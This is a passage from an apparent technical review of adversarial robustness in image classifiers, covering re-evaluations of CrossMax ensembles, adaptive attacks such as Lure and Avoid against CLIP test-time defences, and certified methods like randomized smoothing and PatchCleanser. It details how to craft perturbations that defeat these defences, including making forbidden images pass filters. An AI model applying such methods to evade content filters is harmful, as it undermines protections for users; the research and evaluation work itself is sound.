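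On 100 test images per dataset, at 8/255, accuracy fell as follows.

| Dataset | Original evaluation method (%) | Stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9 | 13.6 |

With so few images, the lower figures have a standard error of about three points, which is small compared with the drops of 51 and 34 points. These figures are still upper bounds on accuracy under attack. The defence does better than an ordinary network, which would have almost no accuracy left at this budget, but on CIFAR-10 it keeps only about a quarter as much accuracy as Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017.

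Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tried to rule out gradient masking by attacking a modified classifier. In a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with a mean. Robust accuracy was 39.06%, compared with 57.81% for the full rule, and they argued that masking would have caused a much larger drop. But the modified classifier kept the noise, the shifts and both subtractions, which could still have made the attack fail. They also measured accuracy only on the modified classifier. Zhang and colleagues attacked a simpler classifier and then tested the images on the original, which is more informative because any success counts directly against the defence.

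The readable attack images were also poor evidence of robustness, because a model that produced them lost most of its accuracy to perturbations of standard size.

Aggregation rules that ignore outliers help only while the wrong prediction is an outlier. If one layer out of fifty were attacked, CrossMax would still classify a cat correctly, however confident that layer was. In this threat model, though, the attacker changes the image that all the layers process, and following the gradient of the mean can push many of them towards the same wrong class. Once enough of them agree, a median or a third-highest score gives the wrong answer too. A rule like CrossMax would be better suited to an attacker who can reach only a few members of the ensemble.

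### An error in the first version

The first version of the re-evaluation, from 22 November 2024, reported that accuracy had fallen almost to zero. This was wrong, as Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and limited the change within each round to 8/255. But each new round measured that limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the changes added up.

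When Fort ran the code, the largest change to a pixel value was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could bring it to 160/255, which is 20 times the intended budget of 8/255. The example he printed reached 83/255, about ten times the budget, and the picture is visibly damaged.

Fort found the error shortly before the NeurIPS conference of December 2024, where he and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence as a workshop poster. Jie Zhang, the re-evaluation's first author, confirmed the error on 10 December, and Florian Tramèr, its senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The revised version of February 2025 has three additional authors, including Croce and Hein. The figures of 10.9% and 13.6% come from this version, which limits the perturbations correctly. The correction raised the defence's measured robustness, but it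 remained far below what Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed.

Before the revision appeared, Fort had run his own limited attacks on a stronger ensemble that used 54 layers. He reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 and objected that Zhang and colleagues had tested only a quick demonstration version. The objection is fair, since a better model may well keep more than 13.6% accuracy. But he doesn't give the number of images or the details of the attack, and his figure is still far below the 46.29% first reported for a self-ensemble. There seems to be no later, fuller evaluation of the stronger ensemble.

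Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. In a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people saw the attacked house as a road and the attacked sea as a mountain, as the model did. If a perturbation changes what the picture shows, the original label is no longer a fair test. That can happen with blurry 32×32 images, but two selected examples and a restricted choice of answers don't show how often it does. It would have to happen very often to account for the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10.

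### The adversarially trained versions

Zhang and colleagues couldn't directly test the highest claims, 78.13% and 51.28%, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan didn't release their adversarially trained models. Adversarial training may give these models robustness that doesn't depend on a masked gradient. Networks that process several resolutions at once might also learn more from adversarial training than ordinary networks do, and the failure of the versions without adversarial training doesn't rule this out.

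The published figures can't establish such a benefit either, because these models use the same noise and the same CrossMax rule, and were tested with the same unsuitable attack. Without CrossMax, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a claimed robust accuracy of 46.88%, or 32.03% by AutoAttack's stricter count. Adding the layers and the two other training runs raised the claimed figure by 31 points. In Pérez and colleagues' tests, averaging over fixed views added only about two points to such networks. A fair test would train the same network on the same attacked images with and without the extra resolutions, and attack both versions through a plain mean with enough random draws.

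## Attacks that take test-time correction into account

Several defences run a small optimisation to compute a correction for each image before classifying it. Changing the image also changes the correction, so an adaptive attack has to account for both.

The idea predates its use with CLIP. In *Adversarial Attacks Are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) observed that a perturbation made to fool a classifier also disturbs agreement between views. They measured agreement with a contrastive loss, which is low when embeddings of views of the same picture are close together and those of different pictures are far apart. Their defence searches for a small change to the received image that lowers this loss, then classifies the result. An attacker who knows about the defence must fool the classifier and also keep the views in agreement. Mao and colleagues argued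 that these goals conflict, and reported that the defence still helped against such an attacker.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested a range of defences that adjust to each image at test time. None significantly improved on a robust model that stays fixed at test time, and some weakened the underlying model while adding computation. Xing and colleagues acknowledge in their TTC paper that test-time defences can be vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. They also describe the attack TTC would have to withstand, which maximises the classification loss of the corrected image.

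### Differentiating through a correction

Let $\delta^*(x)$ be the correction that the defender computes for image $x$, so that the classifier sees $c(x) = x + \delta^*(x)$. The attacker's gradient is

$$\nabla_x L\big(c(x)\big) = \left(I + \frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=c(x)} .$$

The last factor is an ordinary gradient at the corrected image. The difficulty lies in $\partial \delta^*/\partial x$, which describes how the correction responds when the attacker changes the image. Suppose the defender takes plain gradient steps of size $\alpha$ on an objective $D(x,\delta)$, such as TTC's distance from the received embedding. If $J_k$ is the derivative of the correction after $k$ steps, then

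$$J_{k+1} = (I + \alpha H_k)\,J_k + \alpha M_k ,$$

where $H_k$ contains the second derivatives of $D$ with respect to $\delta$, and $M_k$ the mixed ones with respect to $\delta$ and $x$. The attacker never needs to write out these matrices, but does need to keep the intermediate results of every step in memory. Each step also multiplies what came before. If $I + \alpha H_k$ doubles some direction at every step, five steps multiply it by 32, and a few unstable directions then swamp the gradient.

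PGD normally uses only the sign of each gradient entry. A tiny change in the image leaves nearly all the signs as they were, so the exact derivative of the correction is zero almost everywhere. But a change of one brightness level may flip many signs and produce quite a different correction. The exact gradient is therefore correct only for changes too small to be useful to the attacker.

Attackers usually get around this by using BPDA with the identity as the approximation, which amounts to dropping $\partial \delta^*/\partial x$. This works well if the correction changes little during the attack. A counterattack's correction changes by design, because it moves the image away from wherever the attacker has put it. R-TPT raises a similar difficulty because it updates the text prompt with a gradient that depends on the image, so an exact attack again needs second derivatives. An attack on any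 of these defences may therefore fail only because the attacker's gradient was poor.

### The attack on MAC

Kim and Um attacked MAC by including the defence in the attack's computation. At each of 100 steps, the attack makes two views of the current image, computes their corrections and weights, and changes the image to raise the loss of the averaged prediction. The forward pass runs all of MAC, but the backward pass treats it as the identity. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy over ten datasets is 17.5%, compared with 45.2% when the attacker ignores the defence.

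The same comparison gives 36.2% for R-TPT, 29.8% for MTA and 2.4% for TTC. These figures can't be used to rank the four methods, even though R-TPT's is the highest, because Kim and Um describe only one attack of this type, and it optimises against MAC. The other methods were apparently tested on images made to fool MAC. MTA did better on these images than on those from ordinary PGD, where it scored 25.8%. The figures also don't support Kim and Um's claim that MAC beats TTC under adaptive attack. That claim may well be true, but testing it would require an attack optimised against TTC as well.

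MAC's 17.5% is probably also too high. DI², which uses no information about the defence, had already reduced MAC to 21.3%, and an attack with full knowledge of the pipeline should lower it by more than another 3.8 points. At least three features of the attack could explain why it didn't.

The first is the step size, which is a quarter of the budget. MAC draws new random views at every step, so the gradient is noisy, and small steps average out the noise. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one draw gives the right sign for a pixel value 58% of the time. With steps of a quarter of the budget, the value ends up on average only 47% of the way from its original level to the limit in the harmful direction. With steps a quarter as large, it would get 84% of the way, although this might take a few hundred steps.

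The attack may also use the identity in the backward pass where it doesn't need to. Kim and Um's description suggests that it treats the rotation and shift of MAC's second view as the identity, along with the correction. If so, it applies the gradient from that view to the wrong pixels. Rotations and shifts are differentiable, so only the correction needs a stand-in. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests of BaRT, exact gradients made the attack clearly stronger than the identity did.

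The attack also gets no gradient from MAC's weights. MAC hardly corrects a view whose embedding moves little under augmentation. An attacker could look for a perturbation that survives small rotations and shifts, which would keep the embedding from moving much and so disable the correction. The loss for such an attack involves only augmentations and embeddings, so the attacker would not need to differentiate through an inner optimisation. Nobody seems to have tried this on MAC.

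### Two attacks on ATAC and TTC

Su and Balogh tested two such attacks on ATAC, which corrects the embedding only if five views all move it in a similar direction. "Avoid" raises the loss of undefended CLIP while making the five movements less alike, so that the correction stays off. "Lure" makes the movements more alike, so that the correction stays on, and raises the loss after the correction. Both attacks replace ATAC's all-or-nothing test with a steep but smooth curve, so that it has a gradient. ATAC's flips and rotations are fixed and its correction is a simple formula, so an attacker can differentiate the whole defence without approximating an inner loop.

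They built equivalent attacks on TTC, which uses a counterattack to correct an image if random noise barely moves its embedding. The attacks estimate this movement from 40 noise draws at each step and simulate a single step of the counterattack.

The table lists the adaptive results for CLIP defences at 4/255 as percentage accuracy. "Ignored" means an attack computed on undefended CLIP. The figures cover ten datasets for MAC and R-TPT, 16 for SCC, and six for ATAC and TTC. The ATAC and TTC averages are calculated from the individual dataset results, because some of the printed averages don't match them.

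| Defence | What the attack included | Steps | Random draws per step | Ignored | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Views, weights and correction, with the identity as stand-in | 100 | 1 | 45.2 | 17.5 |
| ATAC, Lure | Views, test and correction | 10 | None needed | 79.7 | 7.7 |
| ATAC, Avoid | Views and test | 10 | None needed | 79.7 | 24.6 |
| TTC, Lure | Test and one correction step | 10 | 40 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
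| TTC, Avoid | Test | 10 | 40 | 16.5 | 2.4 |
| R-TPT | No attack of its own | – | – | 37.5 | – |
| SCC | No attack of its own | – | – | 27.9 | – |

Lure lowers ATAC's robust accuracy by 72 points in ten steps, a loss of nine-tenths. The accuracies on individual datasets are all multiples of 1/240, so each was probably measured on 240 images, but sampling error is negligible compared with a drop this large.

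Su and Balogh suspect that Lure finds perturbations that the augmentations weaken less. ATAC's formula suggests another possible explanation. If the attacker moves the clean embedding $f_0$ by $a$ and little of that movement survives in the views, the corrected embedding is close to $f_0 - 6a$. An attacker could thus push the image slightly *towards* its true class, and the correction would move the embedding up to six times as far in the opposite direction. Undefended CLIP would classify such images correctly even though ATAC would not, so testing it on the Lure images would show which explanation is better.

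Avoid, which tries to switch off the defence, works less well. Su and Balogh explain that its two goals conflict, because raising the loss of the true class tends to make the five movements more alike. Mao and colleagues had hoped for a similar conflict in 2021. The conflict weakens Avoid but gives no protection against an attacker who can use Lure.

ATAC still compares well with adversarial fine-tuning. On the same six datasets and at the same budget, ten-step PGD with access to the fine-tuned models' weights leaves PMG-AFT with 7.6% accuracy and TeCoA with 6.8%, about the same as ATAC's 7.7% under Lure. ATAC's clean accuracy is 57.3%, compared with 34.1% for PMG-AFT. If 7.7% is close to ATAC's true robustness, ATAC is a much better choice. However, ATAC's true robustness may be lower, because PGD is a well-tested attack on fixed networks, while Lure is a first attempt at attacking a new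 defence and was run with only ten steps and one setting for the balance between its two goals.

The comparison between ATAC and TTC is less fair. TTC's 16.5% comes from five correction steps with a correction budget of 4/255, but Su and Balogh list a budget of 2/255 for TTC in the adaptive tests. If they also used this setting for the final classification, they tested a weaker version of TTC. The stronger version might keep more than 1.1%, though it started from only 16.5%.

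### R-TPT's missing test

Sheng and colleagues computed all their attacks on CLIP before any prompt tuning. Besides PGD, they tried CW, DeepFool and the one-step attack FGSM on pictures of flowers and textures. R-TPT held up about equally well against all of them, which they take as proof of its versatility, but the order of the results suggests a different explanation. On undefended CLIP, FGSM is much weaker than seven-step PGD, leaving 4.8% accuracy on flowers compared with 0.0%. On R-TPT, FGSM is slightly stronger than PGD, leaving 49.2% on flowers compared with 51.9%, and 32.5% on textures compared with 33.5%, apparently with the same ResNet-50 model.

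Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack beating an iterative one among their warning signs. Here, the extra PGD steps probably fit the perturbation more closely to the untransformed view, so it does less damage to the other 63 views. The differences are small, but they indicate that PGD on undefended CLIP doesn't find R-TPT's weakest point. DI² supports this, since it did far more damage to R-TPT than PGD did.

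An attack on R-TPT can bypass the prompt tuning, because most of R-TPT's robustness comes from plain averaging of predictions over the views. An attacker can differentiate this average exactly, drawing new views at every step, and could then try the images that fool it on the full defence, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack on CrossMax.

No group without a competing method seems to have re-evaluated any of these CLIP defences in 2025 or 2026. Su and Balogh's attack on TTC comes closest. Liu and colleagues' "adaptive" tests of SCC are not a substitute, because the attacks don't take the correction into account.

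### Checking an attack that fails

High remaining accuracy can come from the defence or from a weak attack, and the simplest way to find out which is to run the attack for more steps. If accuracy keeps falling from 100 to 1,000 steps, the figure at 100 overstated the defence's robustness. For a random defence, the evaluator should also use smaller steps and take more draws per step until the result stops changing. The published results for MAC all use 100 steps and those for ATAC all use 10, so they don't show whether accuracy had levelled off.

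Another way to check an attack is to give it a much larger budget, which should let a working attack bring accuracy close to zero. When Su and Balogh ran ordinary PGD at 127.5/255, ATAC's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 88.7% over six datasets. They wanted to show that a larger perturbation contains more information about the true label, but the result also shows how badly ordinary PGD measures the defence. The same test with Lure would be informative.

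Gradient-free attacks don't use the derivative, but they are only useful if they run on the complete defence. AutoAttack includes one, but MAC is more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, which is hard to explain unless Kim and Um computed AutoAttack's images on undefended CLIP. In that case, the gradient-free attack was run without MAC's corrections.

Running time limits this check. At the running times given earlier, 5,000 queries by Square Attack take about a minute and a half for ATAC and 12 minutes for MAC. For R-TPT, they take 48 minutes at Sheng and colleagues' speed and more than nine hours at Kim and Um's. A slow defence can thus look robust because testing it properly takes too long. Randomness adds to the problem, since useful changes can't easily be distinguished from lucky draws in a random search.

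Transferring an attack from a simpler model takes less compute and is often stronger. For R-TPT the simpler model is the plain average, and for MAC it is the pair of views without corrections. The evaluator should also keep the worst result for each image across all attacks, as AutoAttack does, instead of reporting each attack's average. Lure and Avoid may well succeed on different images. If they do, ATAC's accuracy against an attacker who can use both is lower than 7.7%.

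### If the attacker doesn't know the defence

Sheng and colleagues argue that their attack is the more realistic one. Few organisations can afford to train a model like CLIP, so most use one of a small number of open versions. An attacker can download the same weights but has "no idea about the victim model's algorithm". Xing and colleagues assume the same attacker in their main experiments.

Some attackers surely don't know which defence they face. For example, someone who posts altered pictures to get past many unknown filters at once can't tailor them to each one. There is also some evidence that not knowing the defence weakens an attack. R-TPT's accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on images that Kim and Um optimised against MAC than on ordinary PGD images, so tailoring the attack to a different defence helped little.

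But the argument assumes an attacker who doesn't know the defence and also uses plain untargeted PGD on a single view. As DI² shows for R-TPT and MAC, an attacker can do much more damage than this without knowing the defence. For ATAC, changing the attack's goal is enough. Su and Balogh tried three attacks at 4/255 that ignore the defence but use less information about the true label. ATAC's accuracy over six datasets fell from 81.4% to 54.1% when PGD stopped at the first wrong answer, to 37.5% when the attack only pushed the embedding away from its original position, and to 35.4% when the attack aimed for a particular wrong class. Many real attackers would want a particular class, for instance to make a forbidden image pass as a harmless one.

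Su and Balogh point out that these figures are still comparable or superior to those of other defences. R-TPT averages 32.6% on the same six datasets, and ATAC under the targeted attack scores higher on three of them and lower on the other three. But R-TPT's results come from the untargeted attack, so this comparison is weak evidence of which defence would do better under the same conditions.

Hiding details from the attacker doesn't restore much protection. Sheng and colleagues computed attacks with six different prompts, such as "a toy" or "art of the" in front of the class name, and the images fooled undefended CLIP in every case, so an attacker doesn't need to know the user's prompt. ATAC's user could keep the rotation angles secret without losing robustness, since a different set of angles gave almost the same robust accuracy (76.7% compared with 76.6%) on samples from five datasets.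 But an attacker can average over all plausible angles. Drawing the flips and rotations at random for each image would be harder to anticipate, but Su and Balogh found that this reduced ATAC's accuracy to 33.1% even under an attack that didn't take ATAC into account.

The code for MAC, TTC and R-TPT is public. An attacker can download CLIP because it is open and popular, and can do the same with a defence once it becomes popular.

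The assumption also favours every defence, including the ones that R-TPT is meant to replace. Sheng and colleagues test the same TeCoA model at 4/255 in two comparisons. Its robust accuracy over seven datasets averages 14.0% in one and 35.9% in the other, with identical clean accuracy. These averages leave out the aircraft pictures, where the attack seems to have been missing. Most likely, they computed the first attack on TeCoA's own weights and the second on ordinary CLIP. In the second comparison, robust accuracy is 44.7% for FARE and 39.1% for R-TPT. So if the attacker knows only the public CLIP weights, a fine-tuned model can be more robust than R-TPT, although R-TPT has much higher clean accuracy (62.5% compared with 46.9%).

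A related argument for these methods is that attacking them takes more computation. Su and Balogh cite as an advantage of ATAC that an adaptive attack takes about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 seconds for TTC. An attacker can still prepare a thousand images in about 11 minutes on one processor. Attacking R-TPT would take much more computation, but an attacker has to do this only for the images that matter, while the defender has to run the extra computation on every image.

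## Proofs of robustness from many views

Every robust accuracy given so far is an upper bound. Some defences come with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the prediction for a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, even against an attacker who knows the whole defence.

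Two methods use many views of an image to prove robustness. One takes a vote among the predictions on thousands of noisy copies and protects against small changes to the whole image. The other masks parts of the image and protects against large changes to one small area.

### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a guarantee for the first method. The defender scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the class that the classifier $f$ most often gives to such copies:

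$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $R$ is the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Stronger noise lengthens the radius if $p$ stays the same, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers $p$.

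### Why noise gives a proof and crops don't

Noise around the clean image produces a cloud of possible copies. Noise around the attacked image produces a second cloud of the same shape, displaced by the perturbation $\delta$. The two distributions share a proportion of

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|\delta\|}{2\sigma}\right),$$

which is 62% for a perturbation of length 0.5 and $\sigma = 0.5$. At most 38 percentage points of the vote can therefore change, however the classifier behaves. A class that had 90% of the vote keeps at least 52% and still wins.

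Cohen and colleagues certify a longer radius by working out which classifier would lose the most votes under a perturbation. That classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, and its winning class keeps a probability of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. In the example, this probability is 61% at length 0.5 and 50% at 0.64. They also prove that the vote shares alone cannot certify a longer radius. The formula limits how fast the winning class can lose its lead as the pixels change, a limit that the inequality for SCC's averaged logits lacked.

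*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes guarantees of this type in general terms, as depending on a distance between two smoothing distributions, one for the clean image and one for the attacked image. The noise therefore need not be Gaussian, but the two distributions must be close.

A fixed set of crops and flips fails this condition. If the attacker changes every pixel value by a single brightness level, nine views of the clean image and nine views of the attacked image have no picture in common. The classifier's predictions on the clean views then put no limit on its predictions on the attacked ones. Choosing the crops at random doesn't help, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 162 padded crops, counting mirrored ones, and the perturbation changes all of them. A proof for such views would need a limit on how fast the network's own output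 can change, which is very hard to compute for a large network.

### From Euclidean length to brightness levels

The attacks in the earlier sections mostly had a per-pixel budget, so comparing them with a certified radius requires converting that budget to a length. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image by ε gives a perturbation of length $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4ε. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers a per-pixel budget of at most 2.9/255. A perturbation of 8/255 can have a length of 1.74, and certifying that length at $\sigma = 0.5$ requires $p$ of at least 0.99975.

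The guarantee therefore has odd limits. Brightening the whole picture by three levels is a change of length 0.65, just outside the radius, while an attacker can change a single value by up to 163 levels and stay inside it. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, and this mismatch between Euclidean length and visible change is one reason for caution.

Larger images make the conversion less favourable. On a 224×224 image, a perturbation of 1/255 can have a length of 1.52, and one of 4/255 a length of 6.09.

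### How many copies a certificate takes

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on $p$ with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image. To certify $p = 0.9$, the network must assign roughly 90,300 of the 100,000 copies to the guessed class.

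Even complete agreement supports only a limited radius. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is $0.001^{1/n}$.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p$ | Radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Ten copies, a typical number for ordinary view averaging, would certify almost no robustness. Covering perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 at this noise level takes about 27,000 copies, all classified the same way.

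Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet image with 100 copies. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force an abstention by bringing the vote close to a tie, without changing the winning class.

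The noise also has to be much stronger than the attack. With 100,000 copies, certifying a 224×224 image against an attack of 1/255 requires a $\sigma$ of at least 0.4, or about 100 brightness levels. The noise of up to 4/255 that barely helped CLIP was far too weak for a useful certificate. An ordinary network can't classify images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

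### Flips and crops inside the vote

The proof holds for any classifier $f$, including one that already averages over views. Pérez and colleagues used this to combine randomised smoothing with TTE, their wrapper that averages predictions over fixed flips and crops. They passed each noisy copy through TTE and counted the averaged prediction as one vote. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels, with ordinary smoothing and with SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training.

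Their main measure was the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero. At $\sigma = 0.5$, TTE increased it by about 10% with ordinary smoothing and 7% with SmoothAdv. TTE also raised certified accuracy at every radius and noise level, without retraining.

The proof still comes entirely from the noise. TTE helps by making the classifier right on more of the noisy copies. Even a small increase in $p$, from 0.90 to 0.92, lengthens the radius by about 10%, from 0.64 to 0.70. On a CIFAR-10 image, that increase amounts to about 0.3/255 per pixel value. TTE needs one pass through the network for every view of every noisy copy, so eight views take eight times the computation. Using the same computation for more noisy copies would achieve less in this example, because the confidence bound with 100,000 copies is already within 0.3 percentage points of the observed share.

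### Recent certificates and their cost in clean accuracy

Certified accuracy has improved considerably since 2019, mainly because better models now handle the noise. In the original ImageNet tests, $\sigma = 0.5$ gave 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. With $\sigma = 1.0$, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 12%.

Newer systems first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, then pass it to a strong ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares such a system at fixed noise levels with two methods that choose the noise level for each image. The table gives their ImageNet results, in percent, with 10,000 copies per image.

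| Noise level | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen per image (Multiscale) | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Chosen per image (Dual) | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Dual, the paper's own method, uses a second network to pick the noise level. That network needs a certificate too, since an attacker could otherwise change the noise level instead of the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

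Sun and colleagues emphasise Dual's lead over Multiscale, which is 17.1% in relative terms at radius 1.0. But fixed noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ does better than both at every radius from 0.5 to 1.5, with about the same clean accuracy. Fixed noise at that level can't certify radii above 1.60 with 10,000 copies, so choosing the noise per image is useful mainly when larger radii are also needed.

A radius of 1.5 almost covers a budget of 1/255 on these images, so the system with fixed noise provably classifies about a third of ImageNet correctly at that budget. A budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.09, and every radius in the table is far smaller.

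On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with the diffusion model is 86.6% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 73.5% at 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, while an undefended vision transformer can reach 99.0%. At radius 1.75, which just covers a per-pixel budget of 8/255, Dual certifies 8.8% of images, with 70.5% clean accuracy. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The certified 8.8% and the 75.28% under attack measure different things, because adversarial training offers no proof and a smoothed classifier may well resist real attacks on many images it can't certify. Its certificate must cover every perturbation of length 1.75, including ones far outside the per-pixel budget, and allow for the worst possible $f$.

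Running time may become less of an obstacle. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. It reports that certification is nearly ten times as fast and that certified accuracy is higher. The resulting certificate presumably depends on how closely the approximation matches the real network.

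### Masks that hide a patch

Crops and flips gave no proof because the attacker could alter every view. But an attacker who controls only a small patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, cannot alter a view that leaves the patch out, so that view is the same for the clean and attacked images. The attacker can paint anything inside the patch, so the perturbation can be far longer than any radius in the table above. For example, turning a 32×32 patch, which has 3,072 values, from black to white gives a perturbation of length 55.

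*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) places a grid of masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart and the patch is $q$ pixels wide, each mask must be at least $q + s - 1$ pixels wide. For a patch covering 2% of a 224×224 image, this gives 36 masks of 64×64 pixels, each hiding about 8% of the image.

PatchCleanser classifies the image once under each of 36 masks. If all the predictions match, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and classifies the image again with that mask and a second one, trying every mask in the set as the second. If all these two-mask predictions match the first mask's prediction, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no minority prediction passes this test, it returns the majority label.

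The proof requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. PatchCleanser then gives the right answer for any patch of the assumed size, for three reasons:

- At least one mask in the first round hides the patch and gives the right label, so all 36 answers can't agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong dissenting answer fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the right label.
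- If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch is a dissenter. All its two-mask answers are right, so PatchCleanser returns the right label before it reaches the majority answer.

This argument holds whatever pixels the attacker chooses. The check uses no random sampling, so the guarantee has no chance of error. With 36 masks, the check takes 666 passes through the network, one for each mask and one for each pair of masks.

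Xiang and colleagues report that PatchCleanser, using a vision transformer on ImageNet, achieves 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. Without the defence, the same network's clean accuracy is 84.8%, less than one point higher. The best earlier defence had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. Nearly four years after PatchCleanser appeared, *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described it as the state of the art for images with one label. On CIFAR-10, against a 2.4% patch, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 89.1%, and it lowers clean accuracy from 99.0% to 98.7%. A prediction on ImageNet takes about 0.67 seconds. Using fewer, larger masks cuts this to 0.08 seconds but lowers certified accuracy to 44.3%.

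PatchCleanser requires the defender to assume a maximum patch size and the number of patches. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for a 112×112 patch. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% for a single patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. PatchCleanser offers no guarantee against the perturbations in the earlier sections, because they can alter every pixel and leave no clean area after masking.

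Computing the certificate also requires the clean image and its true label, so it can be computed for a test set but not for images received in deployment. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence with certified recovery for images that already contain a patch when received.

### Networks that can read masked pictures

As with TTE's crops, the masks are only useful if the network can classify the masked views. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser was tested on German traffic signs with a 2.4% patch. It certified only 1.7% of images with one normally trained network and 4.8% with another. Training the networks on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The experiment used 2,000 test images and one training run per setting,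 but gains of more than 50 points leave little doubt that the training helped.

Against actual patches, normally trained networks scored slightly lower with PatchCleanser than with no defence (72.8% versus 76.1% on the first network). With mask-aware training, PatchCleanser reached 80.9%.

### One mask or two

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent certified accuracy against patches. It uses a single round of smaller masks, arranged so that six of them hide any possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one class has exactly six votes, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority class. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the paper reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy, the latter 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

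Their theorems prove that the masks cover every patch, but not that the vote is safe. Suppose that, among the views where the patch is visible, the attacker leaves one answer correct and makes all the others the same wrong class. The true class then has seven votes, no class has exactly six, and the majority is wrong. A real attacker may not manage this, but a certificate has to rule it out.

Correct predictions under each mask applied alone can't guarantee robustness, whatever the voting rule. A picture of a cat and a picture of a dog might differ only in two small, widely separated areas. Pasting the dog's version of the first area into the cat picture then gives the same image as pasting the cat's version of the second area into the dog picture. No defence can label this image correctly in both cases, yet a network may classify both originals correctly under each mask alone. A pair of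 masks that hides both areas makes the originals identical, so the network must misclassify one of them, and that picture fails PatchCleanser's check and gets no certificate.

CertMask's 75.5% is not an established lower bound until there is a proof for its vote. Its single round of masking may not save time either. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 1,176 masks for the 2% patch, more than the 666 passes that cover all of PatchCleanser's masks and pairs of masks.

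## Training a classifier to agree across views

A defender can also use augmented views during training, by penalising the network when it gives different predictions for two augmented views of the same image. The trained network classifies an image in a single pass, with no random draws and no correction, so PGD and AutoAttack can target the whole defence without being adapted.

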